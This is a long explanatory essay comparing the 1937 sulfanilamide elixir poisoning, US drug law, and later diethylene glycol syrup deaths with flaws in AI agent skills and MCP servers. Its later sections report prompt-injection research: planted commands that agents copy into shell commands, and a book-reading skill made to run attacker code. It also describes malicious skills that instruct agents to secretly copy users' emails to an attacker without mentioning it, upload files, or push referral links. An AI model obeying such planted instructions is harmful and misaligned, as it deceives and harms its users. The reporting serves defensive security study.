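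Sulfanilamide was well known by 1937, but a mixture of sulfanilamide with seven times as much DEG was not, so the elixir would have counted as new. A company could not send a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. The application had to contain:

1. full reports of the investigations made to show whether or not the drug was safe;
2. a full list of its components;
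3. a full statement of its composition;
4. a description of the methods, facilities and controls used to make and pack it;
5. samples of the drug and its components, if the Secretary asked for them;
6. specimens of the proposed label.

Formally, the application went to the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department included the FDA. It took effect on the sixtieth day unless he refused it or postponed the date, which he could move to as late as 180 days after filing. He had to refuse it if the tests were inadequate, if they showed the drug was unsafe or failed to show it was safe, if the factory's controls were poor, or if he had too little information to decide. The company could ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court, which had to accept his findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. He could suspend an application later if experience with patients showed the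 drug was unsafe.

The burden of proof therefore lay with the company. The FDA could refuse a drug for lack of evidence, without running its own experiments or showing that anyone would come to harm. Wax describes how this changed the agency's work from confiscating bad drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones. The waiting period, however, favoured the company, because if the FDA was slow or overlooked something, the drug became legal on day 60 without anyone's approval.

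Massengill had done no toxicity tests, so it could not have supplied the first item on the list. A more careful company might have got further, because the Act named no particular test or animal and asked only for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". The elixir might well have passed a short trial on rats, and the examiner would have had to know to ask for more.

Section 505 also had no step for checking whether a company was right to treat its product as established. In 1937, Samuel Massengill had argued in his defence that sulfanilamide had been approved and widely used in other forms. A company that reasoned the same way after 1938 might never have applied, and the FDA would have found out only after the medicine was on sale. But the penalties were heavier by then: up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine for a first offence, and up to three years and $10,000 for one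 committed with intent to mislead.

### Where excipients fit in

The tests in an application had to show that "such drug", meaning the finished medicine, was safe. The application listed the medicine's solvent and flavourings as components, but their suppliers filed nothing, and no excipient had its own approval. Colours made from coal tar were an exception, because the Secretary had to list the harmless ones and arrange for each batch to be certified. The 1938 Act would therefore have required a certificate for the elixir's trace of amaranth, a red coal-tar dye, but not for the solvent that made up 72% of the bottle.

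There is a good case for judging the whole mixture, because the same excipient can be harmless in one medicine and deadly in another, depending on the dose, the patient and how the medicine enters the body. A general certificate for DEG would have given little evidence about whether swallowing 50 g a day was safe. Tests on the finished product can also reveal harm that two ingredients cause together, though they are less useful for showing which ingredient caused the harm. The findings apply only to that product, so a company that uses the same solvent in a different medicine has to justify it again.

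Congress later chose the other approach for food. Amendments in 1958 and 1960 required a finding that an additive or colour was safe before companies could use it. FDA Consumer lists them among the measures that first barred substances of unproven safety from the US food supply.

The basic arrangement for medicines has lasted. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* (2016) still requires reports on whether "such drug is safe", so the FDA normally reviews a new inactive ingredient as part of the application for a medicine that contains it, with toxicity studies to support that use. The FDA also publishes a database of the inactive ingredients in approved medicines, which lists how patients take each one and in what amount. A company that uses a listed ingredient in the same way and within that amount can expect a shorter review. A company that wants to use a solvent not found in any approved medicine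 has to supply the safety evidence itself.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The 1938 rule faced a major test in September 1960, when an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Doctors in West Germany, Britain and elsewhere gave the drug to pregnant women, among others, and it caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer who had helped with the animal experiments on the elixir as a graduate student, reviewed the application. She found the evidence incomplete and asked for more. Each time the company sent a new version, the sixty-day review period restarted, and she again found the application incomplete. The company withdrew it in March 1962, a few months after doctors in Germany had connected the drug with the birth defects.

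The 1938 Act let Kelsey hold thalidomide back for insufficient information, before anyone had shown that it harmed unborn children. But if she had let one deadline pass, the drug would have gone on sale. The Act also exempted drugs that qualified experts were using only for research. Under that exemption, the company had given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors, and some of their patients had babies with the birth defects that thalidomide causes.

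As in 1938, the thalidomide scandal helped to pass a bill that was already before Congress and was mostly about something else. *Public Law 87-781* (1962) inserted "and effectiveness" after "safety" in the definition of a new drug, so companies now had to show that a medicine worked. This requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative, or sulfanilamide, which cured infections. It did lead the FDA to withdraw approval of other products, including medicines containing citrus bioflavonoid, whose maker had offered no "adequate and well controlled investigations" of their effect. That case reached the U.S. Supreme Court. Congress exempted older medicines from the new test only if they had been on sale before the amendments, were not new drugs under the 1938 definition and had no application in effect.

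Two other changes in 1962 relate more directly to the failures of 1937 and 1960. Congress stopped applications from taking effect automatically after sixty days, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug. It also required manufacturers to follow "current good manufacturing practice", the methods and controls that ensure a medicine has the identity, strength, quality and purity its maker claims.

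## Later poisonings with the same chemical

Approval before sale did not end the deaths from diethylene glycol (DEG). *Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain* (2025), a joint report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Health Organization, counts at least 25 poisoning incidents since 1937 involving DEG or its chemical relative ethylene glycol (EG). They caused more than 1,300 deaths, about 105 of them from Massengill's elixir. A few incidents involved wine, beer or toothpaste, but most involved medicines, often cough or fever syrups for small children.

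The table shows seven of these poisonings. The figures come from UNODC and WHO, except those for India in 2025, which come from two news reports in The South First, *WHO sounds alarm on toxic Indian cough syrups* (2025) and *WHO warns of regulatory gap as toxic cough syrups kill 21 children*.

| Where and when | Medicine | Reported deaths | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 1990–92 | paracetamol syrup | 339 | DEG in the propylene glycol or glycerin |
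| Haiti, 1995–96 | two paracetamol syrups for children | about 100 | imported glycerin containing 24% DEG |
| Panama, 2006 | cough syrup | 291 | imported glycerin containing 22% DEG |
| The Gambia, 2022 | four syrups from one Indian manufacturer | 66 | DEG and EG in the syrups |
| Indonesia, 2022 | syrups from local manufacturers | 150 to 200 | EG and DEG sold as propylene glycol |
| Uzbekistan, 2022–23 | two syrups from one Indian manufacturer | 68 | 17% to 31% DEG or EG in the syrups |
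| India, 2025 | three cough syrups | 23 | 0.6% to 48.6% DEG in the syrups |

The death counts are approximate. UNODC and WHO give both 150 and 200 for Indonesia. The Indian figure dates from 14 October 2025, less than a week after the date that WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* (2025) gives for India's report of the contamination.

The evidence that the syrups caused the deaths is strong. In *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*, Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023) called the link between the medicines and the kidney injuries in The Gambia likely. Another study of the outbreak, *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*, found that children who had taken the four imported syrups had higher odds of kidney injury than those who had not. Laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland had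 found high levels of DEG and EG in samples. The illness also resembled that of 1937. In *Sudden Spurt in Pediatric Patients with AKI in Uzbekistan*, Murtalibova, Sethi and colleagues (2023) describe an epidemic in which patients passed little or no urine and lost alertness.

Doctors can now do more for such patients than they could in 1937, if they have the equipment. *Fatalities Associated with Ingestion of Diethylene Glycol-Contaminated Glycerin*, an early report on the Haiti poisonings by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, covers 86 children with kidney failure. Ten went to American hospitals for intensive care and dialysis, and nine were still alive when the report appeared. Of the 76 who stayed in Haiti, only one is known to have survived. Some of that difference may be because sicker children could not fly.

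### A safe recipe and the wrong liquid

Massengill deliberately used DEG, but the later recipes called for glycerin or propylene glycol, two thick, sweetish liquids that are safe to swallow in their pharmaceutical grades. Somewhere between the chemical plant and the medicine factory, someone replaced them with DEG or EG, diluted them, or sold an industrial grade as a pharmaceutical one. All four liquids are colourless and have little or no smell, so a worker opening the drum would not notice anything wrong.

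A regulator reviewing such a recipe would have had no reason to refuse it. According to WHO slides on 22 incidents between January 2020 and October 2023, the countries of manufacture had duly authorised the contaminated products. However, UNODC and WHO found that the syrups sent to The Gambia were for export only and had no licence for sale in India. In Cameroon, 12 children died after taking a syrup that was apparently not registered.

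Small amounts of DEG and EG can form when a chemical plant makes glycerin or propylene glycol, so most regulators tolerate up to 0.10%. One manufacturer told UNODC and WHO that its tests found about 0.008%. Levels of 22% or 24% are far too high to be a by-product of careful manufacture or residue from a dirty tank. A level of 1% or 2% is harder to interpret because industrial grades are refined less.

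Suppliers usually substitute the poison to save money. In 2005 a Chinese trader with forged documents received an online order for a ton of pharmaceutical propylene glycol, bought a ton of diethylene glycol (DEG) at half the price and delivered that instead. The manufacturer used it in an injected medicine, and 14 hospital patients died. *It's happening again*, a 1996 commentary in a toxicology journal, had already blamed recent poisonings on money and predicted more unless oversight became much stricter. The contaminant has since changed with prices. By February 2025 DEG cost nearly as much as pharmaceutical propylene glycol, while ethylene glycol (EG) cost about half as much and had become the more common contaminant.

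Propylene glycol roughly doubled in price during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may help explain the cluster of deaths in 2022. In Indonesia, a businessman whose company was struggling downloaded the logo of a multinational chemical manufacturer and stuck it on drums of EG. A distributor then certified the contents as fit for medicines without testing them. Another supplier bought the drums in good faith and sold them to a regular customer, which made 70 batches of children's syrup. But UNODC and WHO point out that poisonings also happened in years with no obvious shortage.

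### Panama's 46 drums

The cough syrup that killed 291 people in Panama came from a factory run by a government hospital. UNODC and WHO traced its glycerin through three traders to a manufacturer in China, which said it made only industrial-grade glycerin and was not authorised to make the pharmaceutical grade. Yet the certificate of analysis, the sheet of laboratory results that a supplier sends with each batch, listed a purity of 99.5%, the level required for pharmaceutical glycerin.

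A Chinese trader bought the glycerin and replaced the manufacturer's details on the certificate with its own. It sold the drums to a trading company in Spain, which replaced the trader's details with its own. The Spanish company said it had not known that the glycerin was for people to swallow. A broker in Panama then stored the drums for two years. By then they had expired, and the broker extended the expiry date without testing the contents.

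The hospital factory bought 46 drums labelled as pharmaceutical grade and did not test their contents for identity or impurities. It made 260,000 bottles of cough syrup and distributed more than 60,000. When patients' kidneys began to fail, doctors first suspected lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that many of them were taking. Lisinopril had not caused the kidney failure, but it often causes a dry cough, and doctors had been prescribing the syrup to treat that cough.

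Traders commonly remove the previous seller's name from a certificate so that the customer cannot bypass them and buy directly from the source. A trader can therefore destroy the record of an ingredient's origin without knowing that anything is wrong with the ingredient. In Haiti's case, the glycerin passed through five intermediaries in four countries. By the time investigators reached the Chinese manufacturer, it had stopped production at the site and its records were gone. They found more glycerin from the same route in storage in Rotterdam, but tests showed the same contamination, so nobody used it.

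In 2016 a Panamanian court sentenced the local broker to five years in prison for altering the certificate. It sentenced four people responsible for the laboratory, its supervision or the stores to a year each. Spain dismissed the case against the Spanish company. Chinese authorities concluded that they could not prosecute the manufacturer or the trader, because neither was authorised to deal in pharmaceuticals.

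### A test for every delivery

An identity test that could detect DEG would have protected Panama's patients if it had been run on the drums. At the time of the Haitian outbreak, the US standard for glycerin required infrared spectroscopy, which identifies a substance by the wavelengths of infrared light it absorbs. The CDC report points out that this test would not have detected the DEG in Haiti's glycerin. The liquid was still mostly glycerin, and the two chemicals contain the same kinds of bond, so a manufacturer could have followed the US standard and still poisoned its customers.

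Gas chromatography can distinguish glycerin from DEG and EG. A technician vaporises a small sample, and a stream of gas carries it through a long, thin tube. The three chemicals come out at different times, and a detector measures the amount of each.

The US rules now call for this method. FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023), a guidance document issued after the deaths in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan, explains that manufacturers must run an identity test on representative samples from each shipment of each lot before using an ingredient. For glycerin and propylene glycol, that test includes a limit of 0.10% for DEG and EG. These duties come from binding law. The guidance also recommends sampling every container, because the FDA has seen DEG and EG levels vary widely from one drum to the next.

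A 5 ml teaspoon of syrup at the 0.10% limit contains about 5 mg of DEG, far below a fatal dose. A teaspoon of Coldrif, the Indian syrup with 48.6% DEG, contains about 2.4 g. The smallest fatal dose recorded in 1937 was 1.1 g per kilogram of body weight. At that dose, five or six teaspoons of Coldrif could kill a child weighing 12 kg.

Massengill's DEG would have passed an identity test, so protecting its customers required a toxicity test. The Panama factory needed an identity test. Even years of animal tests on cough syrup made with real glycerin would not have revealed that the 46 drums delivered later contained DEG. Safety therefore requires both testing the design once and checking each delivered ingredient.

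Testing each finished batch can catch a bad ingredient, but only if the laboratory looks for the right poison. The Daily Star's *Drug custodian was careless*, a report on a Bangladeshi court case, describes a 1991 test of a syrup called Flammadol that found nothing suspicious. A year later, another test found diethylene glycol in the same batch. The director of the hospital involved told the court that nobody had checked the syrup for toxicity the first time, although a kidney specialist had already warned about adulterated drugs.

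### Why manufacturers still skip the test

In seven of the eight poisonings that UNODC and WHO studied in detail, it appears that nobody tested the ingredient for DEG or EG before using it. In the eighth, the Chinese case, the manufacturer's laboratory ran a basic test and got results that did not fit propylene glycol. The company issued a false certificate and used the liquid anyway, allegedly to keep to its production schedule.

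Cost is part of the explanation, because the standard equipment is expensive and small manufacturers often do not own it. Sending samples to an outside laboratory also costs money and can delay production of a syrup that sells for very little. In 2023 WHO published a cheaper screening test using thin-layer chromatography, which separates chemicals on a coated plate. The test cannot distinguish DEG from EG, and it detects them only at 0.20% or above, which is twice the permitted limit. But it is sensitive enough to flag every contaminated syrup and ingredient whose level appears in the table above.

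WHO's manufacturing rules let a company accept a supplier's certificate in place of full testing, as long as it audits the supplier and periodically checks the results. A company that relies on the certificate but skips these checks saves money on every batch, usually without consequence. UNODC and WHO found that regulators do not oversee the manufacturers and distributors of these high-risk excipients. In 2003 WHO proposed a certification scheme for ingredients, but few countries showed interest.

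A manufacturer that skips the test is also unlikely to be caught before someone dies. The Gambia imports all its medicines and had no laboratory to test them. Exporting countries often inspect medicines for export less strictly than those sold at home. In Uzbekistan, the importer paid an official a $33,000 bribe to avoid scrutiny of the product.

Pakistan's experience suggests that better access to testing helps. In February 2024 its regulator warned manufacturers to test high-risk ingredients, and it let them send samples to a government laboratory at a reasonable price. Detections rose, and by March 2025 the regulator had issued 12 alerts about contaminated ingredients. One batch sold as propylene glycol was 91% EG. Pakistan has recorded no deaths from its contaminated syrups, though this may be partly luck. The Pakistani syrups found in The Gambia and the Maldives in 2023 contained less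 than 2% EG, much less than the syrups that killed children in Uzbekistan.

After the Gambian deaths, India began testing all syrups for export, but the children who died in 2025 had taken syrup sold within India. They were all under five and lived in one district of Madhya Pradesh, according to Citizen Digital's *WHO warns of contaminated India cough syrups*, and Indian officials said none of the contaminated medicine had been exported. The South First reported that WHO's complaint this time was about a gap in India's screening of medicines for its own market.

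## Accidental flaws in tools and plugins

Massengill's chemist chose diethylene glycol (DEG) in good faith, and nobody at the company tested whether it was safe to swallow. The closest equivalent in an AI system is a skill, plugin or MCP server whose author means well but has not checked what can happen when an agent uses it. Li and colleagues looked for accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and then tested how many an attacker could exploit. They left out deliberately harmful skills, which need different methods.

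### How the researchers searched a whole registry

In this study, the attacker can write a web page, document or email that the agent will read, but cannot change the skill, the registry or the user's request. The attacker wants to run commands or read passwords on the user's computer, and a flaw in an honest author's skill may make this possible.

The researchers began with automatic scanners. One compared the skills' dependencies with a public database of known vulnerabilities. Another traced text from the agent through each skill's own Python and JavaScript code to see whether the computer could end up executing that text. Two more searched for risky installation instructions and for passwords that a skill prints where the agent can read them.

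Such scanners raise many false alarms, so one researcher reviewed all 3,428 cases that the four main scanners flagged, and a colleague independently checked samples. The review took about two person-months.

Reading code can show that a flaw exists, but not whether an agent would trigger it, so the researchers ran two experiments. In the first, they tested 40 flagged cases by feeding a harmless planted command directly to the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fake passwords. In the second, they gave a working agent 200 other flagged skills, along with outside content containing a planted command, and checked whether the command ran.

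### Old flaws in borrowed code

Most skills on ClawHub declare no dependencies. The scanner could identify exact dependency versions for about 3,100 skills, and 1,555 of those (49.6%) relied on at least one version with a known vulnerability. Those 1,555 skills make up 3.2% of the registry.

Of the 1,555 skills, 78.3% had at least one vulnerability that was already public when the author published the skill. By contrast, earlier research on npm, the main registry for JavaScript libraries, found that 93% of vulnerabilities had entered other projects before anyone disclosed them. The 78.3% figure somewhat overstates the skill authors' carelessness, because many of them named a library without a version and the scanner filled one in on the day of the scan. The share is 57.1% when counting only versions that the authors specified.

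When a vulnerability was already public before the skill was published, it had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed version of the library existed in 98.6% of cases. Watkins would have had to find and interpret a few papers on rats to learn that DEG was dangerous, whereas a skill's author could have run the same open-source scanner that the researchers used. Skill authors rarely replaced the vulnerable version later.

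Much of the problem comes from copying whole lists of libraries. A standard Python command lists every library on a computer with its exact version, and some authors published the full list with their skill, even if the skill didn't need all those libraries. Five authors' lists account for 85.8% of the vulnerable versions that Python authors had specified exactly. One author put the same 127-line list into 40 skills.

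This also helps explain why so few of the vulnerabilities matter. An attacker can use a flaw in a library only if the skill calls the faulty function and text from the agent reaches it. Li and colleagues found such a path in 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%. In about three-quarters of the skill-vulnerability pairs, the skill never loaded the library while running. Many other vulnerabilities only let an outsider crash a server, and a skill does not act as a server.

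Even the 47 are mostly mild. Fifteen are password leaks that happen only if the user keeps passwords in one particular file. Only five involve the more serious types of flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run code.

Everyone who drank the elixir swallowed the solvent, but a vulnerable library can sit on a disk for years without running. So although half of the skills with dependencies have a known vulnerability, that figure greatly overstates how many people those vulnerabilities endanger.

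### Flaws in the authors' own code

The code scanner flagged 848 skills, and the reviewers confirmed an exploitable flaw in 315 of them, or about 0.6% of the registry. They later scanned two more types of JavaScript file and found another 32. In most cases the skill's code inserted text from the agent into an operating-system command, as in the travel skill described earlier.

One skill for reading e-books sends excerpts from a book to a language model, asks the model to write a short program that finds the chapters, and runs whatever program the model returns. An attacker can hide an instruction in the book's text that gets the model to add the attacker's code to the program. That code then runs with access to the user's login keys and to secrets that other skills have stored. If the program fails, the skill sends the error back to the model and tries again, which gives the attacker up to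 three more chances. The skill does what its author intended at every step, so a test with an ordinary book would reveal nothing wrong.

In 16 of the confirmed cases, the skill's author described the risky operation in the SKILL.md file without recognising the danger, for example by telling the model to write code that the script will execute.

These flaws were much easier to exploit than those in dependencies. In the sandbox, the researchers exploited 21 of the 22 flaws in authors' own code from start to finish, but none of the 14 known vulnerabilities in dependencies. The remaining flaw was in a skill that checked its input and rejected the planted text. Four of the skills had some defence, but the researchers got past all four with text written for that purpose. Forty cases are too few to give a precise rate, but the difference is too large to be chance.

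Vulnerable dependencies are about five times as common as exploitable flaws in a skill's own code, but skills with an exploitable flaw in their own code outnumber those with a reachable dependency flaw by almost seven to one. A registry that ranked its skills by number of alerts would put most of its effort into dependency flaws, which are the smaller problem.

The other two scanners found less. The researchers estimate that about 910 skills contain a risky installation instruction in SKILL.md, such as downloading a script from the internet and running it without reading it. These instructions have no effect unless the agent follows them. The researchers confirmed only 22 skills that print a real password or key, though a sample suggests there may be around 125 more.

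Altogether, 381 skills had a reachable dependency vulnerability, an exploitable flaw in their own code or a confirmed password leak. They had 529,181 downloads, though automatic copying between sites inflates that count. The typical flawed skill had slightly more downloads than the typical skill on ClawHub, so popularity doesn't show that anyone has tested a skill.

### The agent's own part

In the second experiment, the planted command ran with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). In 95 of those 97 cases, the agent copied the attacker's text into its own command line without quotation marks, so the shell could execute it before the skill started.

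The researchers then repeated the 97 successful attacks with and without a shell. The attack worked with 92 skills when the agent again sent its commands through a shell, and with 10 when the host program passed the text straight to the skill. Those 10, or 5.0% of the 200, are the only cases in which the planted command ran through a flaw in the skill itself.

The table divides the 200 skills by whether the reviewers had confirmed a flaw in the skill's own code.

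| What happened to the planted command | Flaw confirmed (70 skills) | No flaw confirmed (130 skills) |
|---|---|---|
| It ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 |
| It ran, but not through the skill's own flaw | 31 | 56 |
| It got to the risky code, but a missing library stopped it | 13 | 5 |
| A check in the skill blocked it | 3 | 15 |
| The agent never delivered it to the risky code | 13 | 54 |

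The command ran with 43% of the skills that had no confirmed flaw and with 59% of those that had one. An inspector could have correctly approved all 130 skills without a confirmed flaw and still left the user exposed with 56 of them. A count of flawed skills misses this danger, which arises from how the agent and its host program build and run commands.

Changing the host program would have stopped most of these attacks without any author rewriting a skill. The 1938 drug law required tests of the finished medicine instead of a separate approval for each inactive ingredient. By the same reasoning, the finished product here is the skill together with the agent and the host program, and testers learn little about that combination from testing the skill alone.

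The researchers drew their 200 skills only from those the code scanner had flagged, so the 48.5% figure is not an estimate for all of ClawHub. They did not try the attack with unflagged skills, though the result for the 130 suggests that many unflagged skills would be exposed too. The 5.0% is a lower bound, since 18 more skills might have failed if the missing libraries had been installed.

The choice of model is a more serious limitation. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and by late 2026 people were using far more capable ones. Li and colleagues argue that the attack through the shell should work elsewhere because it depends on the host program, but it also depends on whether the model copies the attacker's text. In a small pilot with five skills, the larger GPT-4o refused to copy text that was recognisably code, though it still passed on text that looked like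 an ordinary web address or date. A newer model might do better, but the experiment does not show by how much.

The true number is probably higher than 315, because the scanner covered only Python and JavaScript, and 14% of the skills also contain shell scripts. The count is also uncertain because the two reviewers disagreed fairly often about the 848 flagged skills, mainly over whether a setting came from the agent or from the person who installed the skill. It covers only one registry, ClawHub. The researchers planted every attack themselves, so they measured what an attacker could do and have no evidence of how often anyone has done it.

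### Flaws in MCP servers

MCP servers have similar problems, although nobody has examined them with the same combination of methods. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that 24 of the 119 public vulnerability records that seemed to concern the protocol actually did. Most of the 24 were rated critical or high severity, and a common type was command injection, where a server executes text it should have treated as data. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) used security notices in code repositories as well as public vulnerability records, and collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers. People are more likely to report serious flaws than trivial ones, so neither collection shows how common or severe the flaws are in general.

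Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live MCP servers that anyone on the internet could contact in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. One let an outsider send commands to the server's database. Another could be used to make a server contact an internal address that cloud companies use to hand out login credentials.

Padilla also found that 91.8% of the servers did not use OAuth, a standard way of checking who is calling. Some of those servers offer only public information, and others may check callers another way, so the figure may exaggerate the problem. But the survey also found 687 tools that let a caller run operating-system commands with no access control, and there is rarely a legitimate reason to offer that to strangers.

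A tool can also work exactly as its author intended and still help an attacker. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, placed marker text in files, settings and requests, ran MCP servers from public repositories, and checked whether the markers appeared in output that a model would read. They could run only 35 of 100 repositories. Of the 33 they then tested more thoroughly, 12 returned marker text. Some of that is harmless, since a file-reading tool is meant to return file contents. It becomes a leak when a stranger's email causes the agent to read the wrong file, and the tool cannot check where the request really came from.

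Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, built servers with six ordinary developer mistakes, such as letting an email tool send to any address without a check. They attacked these servers in 2,579 runs with four models, and the attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time. Two of the three kinds of attack involved a tool or description that the attacker had written or altered, so the overall rate reflects sabotage as well as honest mistakes. The third kind, in which the attacker hid instructions in an image, succeeded most often, at 38.7%. The rates are useful for comparing attacks, but they are a poor guide to how often real servers fail because the scenarios were built to contain mistakes.

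### Skills that make the work worse

A component can also do harm with no attacker and no security flaw. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 87 tasks with and without skills meant to help. They tested all nine combinations of three models and three host programs. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills raised the success rate in some combinations and lowered it in others.

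The records of the agents' work suggest that these reversals occur because a skill may recommend a procedure that one model can carry out easily but another struggles with, when the struggling model would have done better by finding its own way. Random variation between runs probably explains some of the reversals, but not the general pattern. Medicine had a comparable problem with benzyl alcohol, which adults tolerated in injections but which poisoned premature babies. Someone who has tested a skill with one model does not know how it will work with another.

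Users cannot easily work this out from a skill's description. Cheng and colleagues ranked alternative skills by how relevant they looked for the 23 tasks that called for a single skill. In 23% of the comparisons, a lower-ranked skill produced better results than the top-ranked one.

Large companies leave gaps in their testing too. Alibaba Cloud publishes skills that tell agents how to set up and manage rented computers, where a mistake can cost money or change the wrong machine. *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company lists every action a skill's instructions call for and counts how many its tests would exercise.

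Alibaba Cloud requires each skill to score at least 80% for test coverage. At the first assessment, 57 of 157 skills (36.3%) fell short. In a typical case, the only test of a skill for putting a website online starts with a private network already in place. The test passes, but nobody has tried the instructions for creating a network or for cleaning up after a failure. Massengill's laboratory likewise checked only the elixir's flavour, appearance and fragrance before approving it. Unlike Massengill, Alibaba Cloud found its gaps before release. However, a high score shows only that tests exist for each action, not that the skill is safe.

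### Two accidental data exposures

Operators have described accidents in which a flawed component affected real users, including an early one involving ChatGPT in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the flaw was in redis-py, an open-source library that the company's servers used to fetch users' details from a fast temporary store.

The servers kept a pool of connections to the store and reused them. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually the leftover data were of the wrong type and caused an error. Sometimes they matched the expected type, and one user received another's information. At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI changed its own server software and accidentally caused many more cancellations, which gave each connection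 a small chance of returning the wrong data.

Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The flaw may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. OpenAI didn't say how many people that was, but believed that very few people's data had actually reached someone else. It took ChatGPT offline, sent the library's maintainers a fix, and added a check that the data returned belongs to the user who requested it, which would have contained the fault whatever its cause.

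The second accident involved an MCP server from Asana, which sells software for organising work. Asana told investors in a 2025 quarterly report that a flaw in its MCP feature had potentially made some customers' data accessible to other users of the feature. The flaw was in Asana's own code, but for customers who had connected their AI systems to the server, that code was an outside component they could not inspect.

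The security company UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, dates the server's release to 1 May and the flaw's discovery to 4 June. Asana took the server offline immediately but did not notify customers until 16 June. In the meantime, its status page described the interruption as maintenance, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). Asana found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw or viewed another customer's data, and it asked customers to delete any data they had received that was not theirs.

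The harm in both cases was a loss of privacy, or the risk of one. Neither company reported a death or an injury, whereas the elixir killed about 105 people in 1937. Such accidents are also harder to notice. Doctors in Tulsa raised the alarm because their patients were dying. Asana's server ran for five weeks before anyone found the flaw, and OpenAI could not rule out that a few emails had gone to the wrong people before 20 March.

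## Malicious components and changes made after review

Li and colleagues excluded deliberately harmful skills from their search of ClawHub, but other researchers have searched for them. The largest campaign those researchers have described is ClawHavoc, in which attackers uploaded many skills to ClawHub in early 2026 that were designed to steal from the people who installed them.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

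ClawHub supplies skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people connect to their email, files and messaging accounts. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, and one account was responsible for 354.

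Another security company, Koi (2026), then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and a researcher checked every finding. Koi counted 341 malicious skills (12%), of which 335 seemed to come from one campaign. They were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers, office tools and, in 28 cases, automatic updaters. Their professional-looking documentation listed a helper program as a requirement, but the helper was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency. The Mac version was a commercial product that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

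By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, so the number had more than doubled while the share had fallen below 8%. Antiy had already counted 1,184 by 5 February, but its count is higher because it includes packages that ClawHub had since removed. Only 12 accounts had uploaded the packages Antiy counted, and two of those accounts had uploaded 90% of them. *MalSkillBench* (2026), an academic collection of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, found the fake-helper trick in 86.3% of them. These percentages therefore reflect how much a few accounts uploaded, and are a poor guide to a user's chance of installing something harmful.

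Nobody has counted the victims. Antiy reports 14,285 downloads for 60 malicious skills that were still available when it published, but a download does harm only if the user or the agent then installs the fake helper. Both companies sell protection against malware, so they have a commercial interest in reporting high numbers.

ClawHub removed the malicious skills it knew about, let users report others, and added automatic scanning. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks (which now sells Koi's product), still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the ClawHavoc trick with new malware. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so the five it found don't show how common malicious skills were after the scanning began.

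Another of the five offered advice on overseas banks and brokers. It stole nothing, but it contained instructions for the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always use the referral links in it. A user would have seen only what looked like expert advice, while the publisher earned commission from the links and could change the list whenever he liked.

### A study of 98,380 skills

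The most careful count comes from an academic paper for the USENIX Security conference, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026. They searched the code for suspicious patterns and had a language model read the instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox for up to a minute, and two of the researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. Most of the other suspicious skills were legitimate tools such as password managers.

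The true number is higher. The researchers rechecked a sample of 413 candidates that had passed the test and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more in all. Another 93.2% contained code that had not activated during the one-minute test, and the study doesn't establish how much of that code was harmful.

Koi's 12% and this 0.16% are compatible. Koi examined ClawHub just after a mass upload, while Liu and colleagues sampled different registries before that upload. They also counted a skill only if they had seen it misbehave. The 0.16% figure depends heavily on one uploader, who published 85 of the 157 skills counted, each imitating a different brand.

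Of the 632 harmful elements the researchers identified, 84.2% were in the plain-language instructions in SKILL.md, which a scanner that reads only code would not check. One email skill told the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to the attacker and not to mention it to the user. Another was a copy of a real presentation skill with three added lines that made the agent upload the user's files to a stranger. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them. The study does not give the number of victims.

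Defences against prompt injection do little to stop malicious tools. Qu and colleagues reviewed 11 defences for agents and found that the general-purpose ones rely on tools doing what their suppliers claim. CaMeL, for example, stops text in an email from controlling which tool the agent calls, but a tool the agent was right to call could still secretly copy files while doing its job.

### Malicious MCP servers

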